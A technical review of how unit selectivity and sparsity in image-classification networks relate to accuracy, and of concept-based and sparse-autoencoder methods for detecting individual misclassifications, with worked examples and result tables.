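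The measure s can also rise when activations grow but their proportions stay the same, which could explain some of the pattern. For example, if the activations 2, 0, 0 and 0 grow to 20, 0, 0 and 0, s rises from 0.37 to 0.75, although the same single filter responds. Activations often grow as a network becomes more confident about its training images, so the rise in s could reflect this growth, and the penalty might work partly by keeping activations small.

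Making activations sparser can also help. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) kept only the strongest 20 per cent of values in each activation map in one layer of a ResNet-18 and set the rest to zero. With this step in place, they trained the network on two sets of ten ImageNet classes. They tested it on ordinary photographs and on versions whose textures a computer had replaced with those of unrelated pictures.

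| Test images | Ordinary network (%) | Sparser network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First set, ordinary | 87.8 | 89.4 |
| First set, textures replaced | 49.3 | 55.4 |
| Second set, ordinary | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Second set, textures replaced | 52.4 | 59.7 |

Accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points on the altered images, and Li and colleagues conclude that sparser activations favour shape over texture. When they also replaced the surviving values in each map with their average, accuracy on the altered images stayed at or above the ordinary network's, but accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped by 3 to 6 points. The locations of a filter's responses seem to provide much of the information about shape, while the exact strength of those responses helps with ordinary photographs.

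Adding the step to AlexNet and VGG-16 after training increased their shape bias, which is the number of images classified by shape divided by the number classified by either shape or texture. Shape bias can rise even if a network gets no better at recognising shapes. For example, if a network goes from classifying 20 images by shape and 60 by texture to 20 by each, its shape bias doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The training results are better evidence because they are based on correct answers.

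The two studies' results are compatible because they change different kinds of sparsity. Huesmann and colleagues made more filters respond at the same position, while Li and colleagues made each filter respond at fewer positions but kept every filter active for every image. A layer could have both properties if all its filters responded strongly to the bird and none to the background. Neither intervention directly controls how many filters carry a concept. Both experiments are also small, since one used low-resolution images and the other used only ten classes at a time.

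### Cleaner features and wrong labels

The experiments with the selectivity term suggest that selective units are unnecessary or harmful for ordinary accuracy. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a setting where more interpretable features do help. They compared ordinary features with monosemantic ones, which each respond to a single kind of thing.

They began with a ResNet-18 trained without labels by contrastive learning, which makes the features of two altered copies of one photograph similar and those of different photographs dissimilar. They obtained monosemantic features either by forbidding negative outputs during this training, after which each feature responds almost only to images of one class, or by training a sparse autoencoder on the finished network. They then trained linear probes on each set of features, using 100 ImageNet classes and making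 some of the training labels wrong.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary features (%) | Non-negative features (%) | Sparse autoencoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| 50% | 56.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 |
| 90% | 34.4 | 48.1 | 45.9 |

The monosemantic features gave no advantage when the labels were correct, but they improved accuracy by 11 to 14 points when 90 per cent of the labels were wrong. A probe can still learn from such labels because the wrong ones are spread over 99 classes, so the correct label remains about 11 times as common as any one wrong label. Monosemantic features also did better when Zhang and colleagues added noise to the test images. When they trained the whole network further on only a tenth of the labelled images, the non-negative version fitted the training images less closely but was 3.9 points more accurate on new ones, which again suggests less overfitting.

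It is less clear whether single units matter for robustness to wrong labels. Rotating the features doesn't change the predictions of a linear probe that starts from zero weights and learns by ordinary gradient descent. A probe trained on a rotated copy of the non-negative features would therefore be equally robust to wrong labels, though few of the rotated units would have a single meaning. The advantage in the table would then come from how the features arrange the images relative to one another. This equivalence doesn't hold for optimizers that treat each feature separately, or when the whole network is trained further.

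Zhang and colleagues' results for noisy images seem to conflict with those of Leavitt and Morcos, who found that *lower* selectivity helped with noise. But Leavitt and Morcos used class labels to change selectivity in all the convolutional layers, while Zhang and colleagues changed only the final features, without labels. Selective units may be useful at the end of a network but harmful earlier, which would fit the different roles of early and late layers in the other experiments.

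### Learning rate, batch normalization and optimizer

Ordinary training settings can also change selectivity and sparsity, even when researchers don't intend it. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied one such setting, the learning rate, in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They used training images with a misleading shortcut. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour of a handwritten digit matches its label in 97.5 per cent of the training images but is uninformative in the test images. A network that relies on colour instead of shape therefore does well in training and badly in the test.

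Their selectivity measure multiplies the usual index by the share of the preferred class's images that activate the unit. This corrects the flaw that a unit responding to only one image of a class can score 1. For sparsity, they measured how well the strongest tenth of the units in a layer can stand in for all of them. If one unit out of ten has an activation of 6 and the others have 1, the score is

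1 − √9 / √45 = 0.55

When a ResNet-18 was trained on Colored MNIST at different learning rates, its accuracy ranged from 68.3 to 91.5 per cent, selectivity in its last hidden layer from 0.38 to 0.63, and the sparsity score from 0.38 to 0.53. All three tended to rise with the learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues found similar patterns with other networks and datasets, including a transformer trained to tell water birds from land birds against misleading backgrounds. A high learning rate also benefited a ResNet-18 trained on full ImageNet.

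Selectivity and accuracy rose together here, whereas rewarding selectivity directly had lowered accuracy. But changing the learning rate affects much more than selectivity. Barsbey and colleagues propose that the change works by making the network confident early in training, when it still relies on the shortcut. Suppose the network favours, by a margin of k, the class that the colour suggests. The loss is then ln(1 + e^(−k)) for an image whose colour matches its label and ln(1 + e^k) for one whose colour is misleading. If 97.5 per cent of images match, the misleading ones contribute about 10 per cent of the total loss when k is 1, but about 95 per cent when k is 5, so these few images then dominate the updates.

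Sparsity does not seem to cause the networks' higher accuracy. At some learning rates, accuracy had already improved while sparsity had not, and Barsbey and colleagues conclude that sparsity is a downstream effect. Selectivity is harder to separate from accuracy because they measured selectivity on test images where colour is uninformative. Units that respond to colour automatically get low class selectivity on such images. The index therefore partly measures whether the network has learned the right feature, which also determines its accuracy.

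Other settings shift the two measures differently. The next table shows the lowest and highest values that a ResNet-18 reached on Colored MNIST as Barsbey and colleagues varied one setting at a time. Momentum carries part of each update into the next. The L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights, and ASAM is a training method that favors weights where small changes hardly affect the loss.

| Setting varied | Accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
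|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2 | 0.44–0.64 |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2 | 0.39–0.63 |
| ASAM | 68.7–91.0 | 0.38–0.51 |
| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3 | 0.46–0.86 |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7 | 0.43–0.87 |

Networks trained with ASAM reached 91.0 per cent accuracy with selectivity never above 0.51. The L2 penalty raised selectivity to as high as 0.87, but its best accuracy was slightly lower, so someone comparing these networks by selectivity alone could easily choose the less accurate one. Highly selective networks could also be accurate. Combining a high learning rate with an L2 penalty gave the highest accuracy, 94.3 per cent, with selectivity of up to 0.85.

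The choice of optimizer, the rule that uses the loss to update the weights, can matter as much. With standard gradient descent, the selectivity of a ResNet-50 on Colored MNIST stayed between 0.20 and 0.46. With an optimizer called PSGD, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, and at the highest sparsity a tenth of the units accounted for nearly all the activity. Barsbey and colleagues also used different learning rates and a different schedule for PSGD, so the optimizer may not explain the whole difference. A higher learning rate helped with both optimizers and with the widely used Adam.

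Batch normalization reduces both selectivity and sparsity. Morcos and colleagues found less selective filters in networks that use it, and Huesmann and colleagues found that it kept sparsity from rising during training. It also improved accuracy in the small network, whereas the learning rates that gave better accuracy also gave higher selectivity and sparsity. The correlation between accuracy and either measure across a collection of networks can therefore be positive or negative, depending on which training setting varies among them.

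### Classifiers built on named concepts

Designers can go further and decide in advance what each unit should mean. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from a photograph, such as "black crown" and "striped breast", then chooses the class from those predictions alone. Designers can make the model sparse by using fewer concepts or by letting each class depend on only a few of them.

If every concept is a yes-or-no answer, the length of the list puts a ceiling on accuracy. With k concepts there are 2^k possible sets of answers, and the model can assign each set to only one species. For 200 equally common bird species, the ceilings are:

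| Concepts in the list | Possible sets of answers | Highest possible accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 100 |

Real models need more than eight concepts, because the properties that people name don't divide the species into equal halves. A model can avoid this limit by describing each species with a different handful of concepts from a long list. The loss in accuracy then depends on how many concepts it takes to separate a species from its closest lookalikes. The decision-support study described earlier used six for a single pair of sparrows.

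The ceiling disappears if the concept predictions can take any value between 0 and 1, because they can then carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Imagine a model with only one concept, "black crown", whose output a is 0.005 for the first species, 0.010 for the second and so on up to 1. If m(c) is the value for species c, a linear classifier with the scores

score(c) = 2 · m(c) · a − m(c)²

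always picks the species whose value is closest to a. This model would be perfectly sparse and perfectly accurate, but its one concept would say nothing about crowns.

Labels can hide a similar mismatch. In the simplified version of CUB, all photographs of a species share one list of concept labels, so a network trained on it can reproduce the list by recognising the species, without detecting any of the concepts. It would predict a black crown for a female goldfinch if the goldfinch list included one. At the rate of disagreement that Saralajew and colleagues found in their 2026 audit, a model that got every species and shared label right would still contradict about a fifth of the annotations for individual photographs.

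## Using unit and concept statistics to find errors

The user of a bird classifier couldn't learn from these training experiments whether to trust its label for one photograph. That takes a monitor, which flags individual predictions that are likely to be wrong. A second task is to find failure patterns, such as errors on goldfinches without a black crown, among photographs whose true labels are available. A third is to explain why the network makes those errors. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a monitor could flag every winter goldfinch without giving a reason, while Guo and Farrell's sentences offered reasons for errors that people had already found.

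### Measuring how well a monitor works

A monitor gives each prediction a score and sends low-scoring predictions to a person. The standard score is the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives any class. The softmax function computes these probabilities by taking the exponential of each class score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, so they add up to 1. Class scores of 3, 1 and 0 for goldfinch, sparrow and tern give a confidence of 20.1 / 23.8 = 0.84.

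Suppose a network labels 20 photographs correctly and 4 wrongly, with these confidences:

| Confidence | Correct predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen error. There are 20 × 4 = 80 pairs, and the correct prediction has the higher score in 10 + 16 + 19 + 20 = 65 of them, so the AUROC is 81 per cent. Random scores would give 50 per cent.

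The false positive rate at 95 per cent detection (FPR95) is the share of errors that pass as correct when the threshold lets through 95 per cent of the correct predictions, so a lower value is better. Letting through 19 of the 20 correct predictions requires a threshold of 0.70, which also lets through two of the four errors, so the FPR95 is 50 per cent.

Confidence can be too high overall and still rank predictions well. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a network whose average confidence was 98.1 per cent on 1,000 images, although its accuracy was 92.4 per cent. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the excess confidence doesn't lower it.

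Filter responses might be better than confidence for finding errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that confidence depends only on the class scores, which leave out much of the information in the layer before them. For example, two photographs could both get a confidence of 0.84 for goldfinch, one because the filters for black crowns and yellow breasts responded and the other because a filter for thistles did.

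### Concepts that help and concepts that mislead

Recognising a concept should help most when few classes share it. *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Xie, Sarker and colleagues, 2017) tested this with an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 16 types of scene with 74.9 per cent accuracy. The study used 50 photographs of each type, in which people had outlined 370 kinds of object.

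For each outlined object in a photograph, a program searched the last convolutional layer for a set of filters that together covered the object. It scored each set by the IoU between the outlined pixels and the pixels that had activated the filters. It started with the best single filter and kept adding filters as long as each one raised the score by more than 0.01. In one bedroom photograph, the bed scored 0.80 and a chair scored 0.29.

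The average score for a scene's objects was only weakly correlated (0.19) with the network's accuracy on that type of scene. In airport terminals, for example, the network recognised floors and ceilings well, but most indoor scenes have those. It also recognised armchairs and shops, but these appeared in only one of the sampled terminals.

Xie and colleagues therefore calculated a uniqueness score for each object:

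U = 1 − (scene types that contain the object) / 16

Walls occurred in 15 of the 16 scene types, so their score was 0.06. Objects with a score above 0.55, which occurred in at most seven types, counted as unique, and the rest as misleading. Both groups included only objects found in more than 40 per cent of the photographs of a scene type. Accuracy rose with the recognition of unique objects (a correlation of 0.45) and fell with the recognition of misleading ones (−0.53).

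These correlations are weak evidence because they come from only 16 scene types, and Xie and colleagues chose the two cut-offs by searching a grid of values for the strongest combined result. Floors and ceilings also occur mainly in indoor scenes, several of which are easy to confuse, such as bedrooms and hotel rooms. The network could misclassify these scenes even if recognising the floor did not contribute to the errors.

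The study also compared only averages for whole scene types, so it doesn't show whether the scores could flag errors on single photographs. Xie and colleagues call an object "sparse" if it appears in few photographs of a scene type, regardless of how many filters represent it.

### Accuracy when a particular unit responds

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) asked whether a network is more accurate on the images that activate an interpretable unit. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. They extended Network Dissection by describing each unit with up to ten concepts, combined with AND, OR and NOT. One unit's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer description showed that the unit responded to many kinds of sports field, but not football fields, and raised the IoU to 0.17.

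The network tended to be more accurate on inputs that strongly activated a unit when that unit's description fitted better. The correlation was 0.31, so fit accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between units. Some of this correlation could come from the scenes themselves. If skyscrapers are easy to describe and easy to classify, units that respond to them will have both well-fitting descriptions and high accuracy.

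The relation was reversed (a correlation of −0.60) in a language network that classified whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The units that were easiest to describe detected shortcuts. For example, one responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. So an interpretable unit can be a warning sign if it detects something that shouldn't decide the answer.

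Mu and Andreas used their descriptions of units to cause errors. One unit that supported the label "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. When they made the water in a photograph blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same edit caused errors in several other networks. A unit that supported "clean room", a dust-free laboratory, also responded to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though this edit didn't work on all the other networks.

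Mu and Andreas picked these examples by hand, so we don't know how often such edits work. But the examples show that describing a unit can reveal a weakness before anyone has seen the network make the corresponding error.

### Ranking concepts to detect errors

In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) built a monitor for CLIP, a model that can compare a photograph with any phrase. They gave each class K visual concepts, such as "humps on back" for camels. CLIP scores the photograph against the concepts of all classes, and the monitor keeps the K concepts with the highest scores. The predicted class is the one with the most concepts among these K, and the confidence is the fraction of the K that belong to that class.

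With K = 4, a photograph whose top four concepts belong to goldfinch, goldfinch, sparrow and goldfinch gets a confidence of 3/4 = 0.75. A second version gives higher ranks more weight. For K = 4, the weights are

ln 5 / ln 120, ln 4 / ln 120, ln 3 / ln 120, ln 2 / ln 120 ≈ 0.34, 0.29, 0.23, 0.14

so the same photograph gets 0.77. If the sparrow concept came first instead of third, it would get 0.66.

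The next table shows results on ImageNet for a CLIP network with a vision transformer. "Concept averages" means choosing the class whose concepts have the highest average score and then using ordinary softmax confidence. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how many errors per 1,000 images pass the monitor when it accepts 95 per cent of correct predictions.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Errors that pass |
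|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names, ordinary confidence | 58.4 | 79.4 | 72.9 | 304 |
| Concept averages, ordinary confidence | 63.2 | 80.8 | 71.3 | 263 |
| Concept counts | 63.0 | 80.8 | 69.2 | 256 |
| Weighted concept counts | 63.2 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 264 |

Most of the improvement comes from using concepts to classify the images, which leaves fewer errors to catch. Ranking the concepts adds little. Even the best version misses more than two-thirds of the errors.

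The gains were larger on some other datasets. On satellite photographs of land use, the weighted version reduced FPR95 from 80.2 to 71.3 per cent. But on another satellite dataset, with a different CLIP network, the simple count worsened the result, raising FPR95 from 87.0 to 90.4 per cent.

The method is useful partly because its top concepts suggest an explanation. In one photograph, CLIP mistook a ship for an automobile, and concepts such as "road vehicle" and "four wheels" ranked high. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the error to a road in the picture. They do not report removing the road to see whether the prediction changed.

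### Concepts with a record of failure

Another approach is to learn from past mistakes which concepts go with errors. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, define the Concept Failure Ratio as

ratio = (training images with the concept that the network misclassifies) / (all training images with the concept)

If 200 training images show snow and the network gets 30 of them wrong, the ratio for snow is 0.15. For a new image, the method finds the ten best-matching concepts. It then uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of error from their ratios, the network's outputs and uncertainty, and the labels of the most similar training images.

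The aim is to choose a small set of images that, once people label them, will reveal as many different faults as possible. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues define a fault as a distinct cause of errors and estimate the number of faults by grouping misclassified images with similar features. The table shows roughly how many faults each method found when limited to 1 per cent of the test images.

| Dataset | Images chosen | Full method | Best rival | Ordinary confidence |
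|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 75 | 68 | 55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78 | 68 | 65 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 405 | 380 | 370 |

The reported improvements are shares of the remaining gap, which makes them look larger. For CIFAR-10, going from 68 to 75 out of a possible 100 closes 22 per cent of the gap (7/32), but the number of faults found rises by only 10 per cent.

The method clearly beats ordinary confidence here, but the measure counts distinct faults, so a monitor that flagged 100 errors with the same cause would be credited with only one fault, even though every flag was correct. The comparison also doesn't show how much the concepts contribute. The ratio was among the most influential inputs to the regression, but Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give no results for the method without it.

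Calculating the ratio from training images has drawbacks too. If a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, nearly every concept has a ratio close to 0. If a concept occurs in just one training image, its ratio is 0 or 1, so a regression trained on that image is given a ratio that already shows whether the network misclassified it. Using images held back from training would avoid both problems. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026), which predicts a cancer-outlining network's failures from its internal concepts, uses both validation and training images.

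Similar statistics can help find failure patterns. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a concept bottleneck model's predictions on validation images to identify error-prone concepts, then uses those concepts to find and explain groups of images on which the model fails.

The Concept Failure Ratio counts images, not filters, so it doesn't measure concept sparseness. Comparing it with the number of filters that carry each concept would show whether sparse concepts are more prone to errors, but Abbasishahkoo and colleagues didn't do this.

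### Training a sparse autoencoder to predict errors

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) looks for signs of error in CLIP's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations for each image patch into 49,152 features. The method averages each feature over the patches and keeps the 300 strongest. A small network, the failure classifier, uses these to label CLIP's prediction as correct, an ordinary error, an error on a damaged image or an error caused by a deliberate attack.

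Training has three stages:

1. The autoencoder learns alone. Its loss is ‖z′ − z‖² + λ · (|h(1)| + |h(2)| + …), where z is the original list of activations, z′ is the reconstruction and h(1), h(2) and so on are the features. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features inactive.
2. The autoencoder stays fixed while the failure classifier learns from examples of correct and incorrect predictions.
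3. Both learn together, with the two losses added up. The features can now change in ways that help separate correct predictions from errors.

The table gives the AUROC for telling correct predictions from errors of any kind.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailSAE | 93.9 | 85.6 | 81.4 |
| SuperMentor, the best rival | 91.7 | 80.6 | 77.6 |
| Weighted concept counts | 85.3 | 77.3 | 60.5 |
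| FailSAE without stage 3 | 82.1 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| CLIP's activations without the autoencoder | 77.6 | 68.2 | 64.6 |

FailSAE outperformed the best competing method by 2 to 5 points. Without its third stage, it would have done worse than that method on every dataset, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder wasn't enough. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 70.4 to 64.6 per cent, so nearly two-thirds of errors still went undetected. The failure classifier was slightly less accurate with all 49,152 features than with the strongest 300.

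Ma and colleagues did not include ordinary confidence in the comparison. The low score for weighted concept counts on ImageNet can't replace that missing result, because the test images in this comparison included damaged and attacked ones.

The third stage also made the features more selective. Features that rarely responded became even rarer. For each feature, Ma and colleagues calculated the entropy of the class labels of the ten images that activated it most. The average fell from 2.60 to 1.96 bits, which is roughly the change from an even spread over six classes to an even spread over four.

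They also checked by eye whether each feature's ten images shared a concept consistent with one class. Among the 1 per cent of features with the strongest average activation, 44.1 per cent passed after failure-aware training, compared with 23.8 per cent in a standard autoencoder. Among the top 5 per cent, the shares were 25.5 and 18.6 per cent. Without the top 1 per cent, those shares fell to 20.9 and 17.3 per cent, so most of the improvement was in the top 1 per cent. The test favours class-specific features, so a feature that clearly detects stripes could fail it.

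Finally, they compared the 1,000 features most often active for correct predictions with the 1,000 most often active for each type of error. The number of class-specific features was 703 for correct predictions, 586 for ordinary errors, 616 for errors on damaged images and 627 for errors caused by attacks.

This is the most direct evidence here that selectivity is related to individual errors, but it doesn't show that losing class-specific features causes them. CLIP may get some photographs wrong because the object is small or partly hidden, and such photographs would activate fewer class-specific features anyway. Ma and colleagues could reduce this problem by comparing each attacked photograph with its unaltered original.

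### Diagnosing one confused pair

Cats and dogs are a good pair for showing how a diagnosis might work. The network in *ShiftGuard* confused them more often than any other pair of classes, labelling 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. Because these numbers are so close, a general preference for one label is unlikely to explain the confusion.

The rest of this example uses invented numbers for four filters in the last layer. The columns for cats and dogs give average activations.

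| Filter | Strongest images show | Cats labelled correctly | Dogs labelled correctly | Cats labelled as dogs | w(dog) − w(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Pointed ears | 6 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| F2 | Fur | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| F3 | Long muzzles | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| F4 | Lawns | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |

Dividing the smaller of the two class averages for correctly labelled animals by the larger shows how much the classes share each filter. The result is 1 for F2, 0.33 for F1, and 0.2 for both F3 and F4. F2 has the same weight for both classes, so fur can't push a cat towards "dog" even though it is the most shared concept.

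Calculating how much each filter changes the dog score minus the cat score is more useful. Multiplying each filter's activation by its weight in the last column and adding the results gives −2.0 for correctly labelled cats and +1.1 for cats mistaken for dogs. Of this 3.1 increase, F1 accounts for −0.5 × (3 − 6) = 1.5 and F4 for 0.4 × (5 − 1) = 1.6. A reasonable hypothesis is that the network mislabels cats when they sit on a lawn with their ears hidden.

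Silencing F4 lowers the average difference for the confused cats from 1.1 to −0.9, so the network would usually label them correctly. Raising F1 to its normal value for cats instead lowers the difference to −0.4, which also corrects the label, so the error can't be attributed to either filter alone.

Silencing F4 would also create new errors. If a dog on a lawn has its muzzle hidden, F3 drops to 1 and the difference is +1.6. Without F4, the difference is −0.4 and the network misclassifies the dog as a cat.

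Editing photographs tests the hypothesis without changing the network. Someone could replace the background of a cat photograph with a lawn, cover the ears, or do both. If the edits affect only F1 and F4, the average differences should be:

| Background | Ears visible | Ears hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Lawn | −0.4 | +1.1 |

Only the combination should usually cause an error. If a plain brown background had the same effect as the lawn, the network would be reacting to something other than grass, perhaps the editing itself.

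A real layer has hundreds of filters, so some will differ by chance between confused and correctly labelled cats. At a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about 26 of 512 filters would appear to matter even if none did. It therefore makes sense to form the hypothesis on half of the 66 confused cats and check it on the other half.

### How far to trust these methods

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that, in careful evaluations, more elaborate scores rarely detect failures better than ordinary confidence does. In *ShiftGuard*, adding a measure of how far an image's features lay from familiar ones made error detection worse than using confidence alone.

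None of these monitors uses the selectivity of a vision network's own filters. A direct test would average the selectivity of the filters behind each prediction, weighted by their contributions, and check whether this average finds errors better than the network's confidence does. Judging by the Monarch unit that Gale and colleagues examined, checking only for inactive filters could raise many false alarms.

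A diagnosis may also apply to only one network. Training starts from random weights, so filter 12 in one trained copy may not match filter 12 in another. The blue-water edit fooled several networks and the igloo did not, which suggests that some weaknesses come from the training images and others from a particular network. Ma and colleagues trained their method three times and its AUROC varied by less than half a point, but they don't say whether the same features appeared each time.

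In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) found that many visually convincing explanations did not match what the network computed. They also found that earlier ways of measuring this failed a basic check: explanations built from random concepts should score worse than real ones.

Interventions are better evidence of a cause, but few have been done so far. When CLIP mistook a truck for an automobile, Ma and colleagues set features associated with automobiles to zero, and the label changed to "truck". This shows that those features supported the wrong answer in that photograph, but not why they were active.
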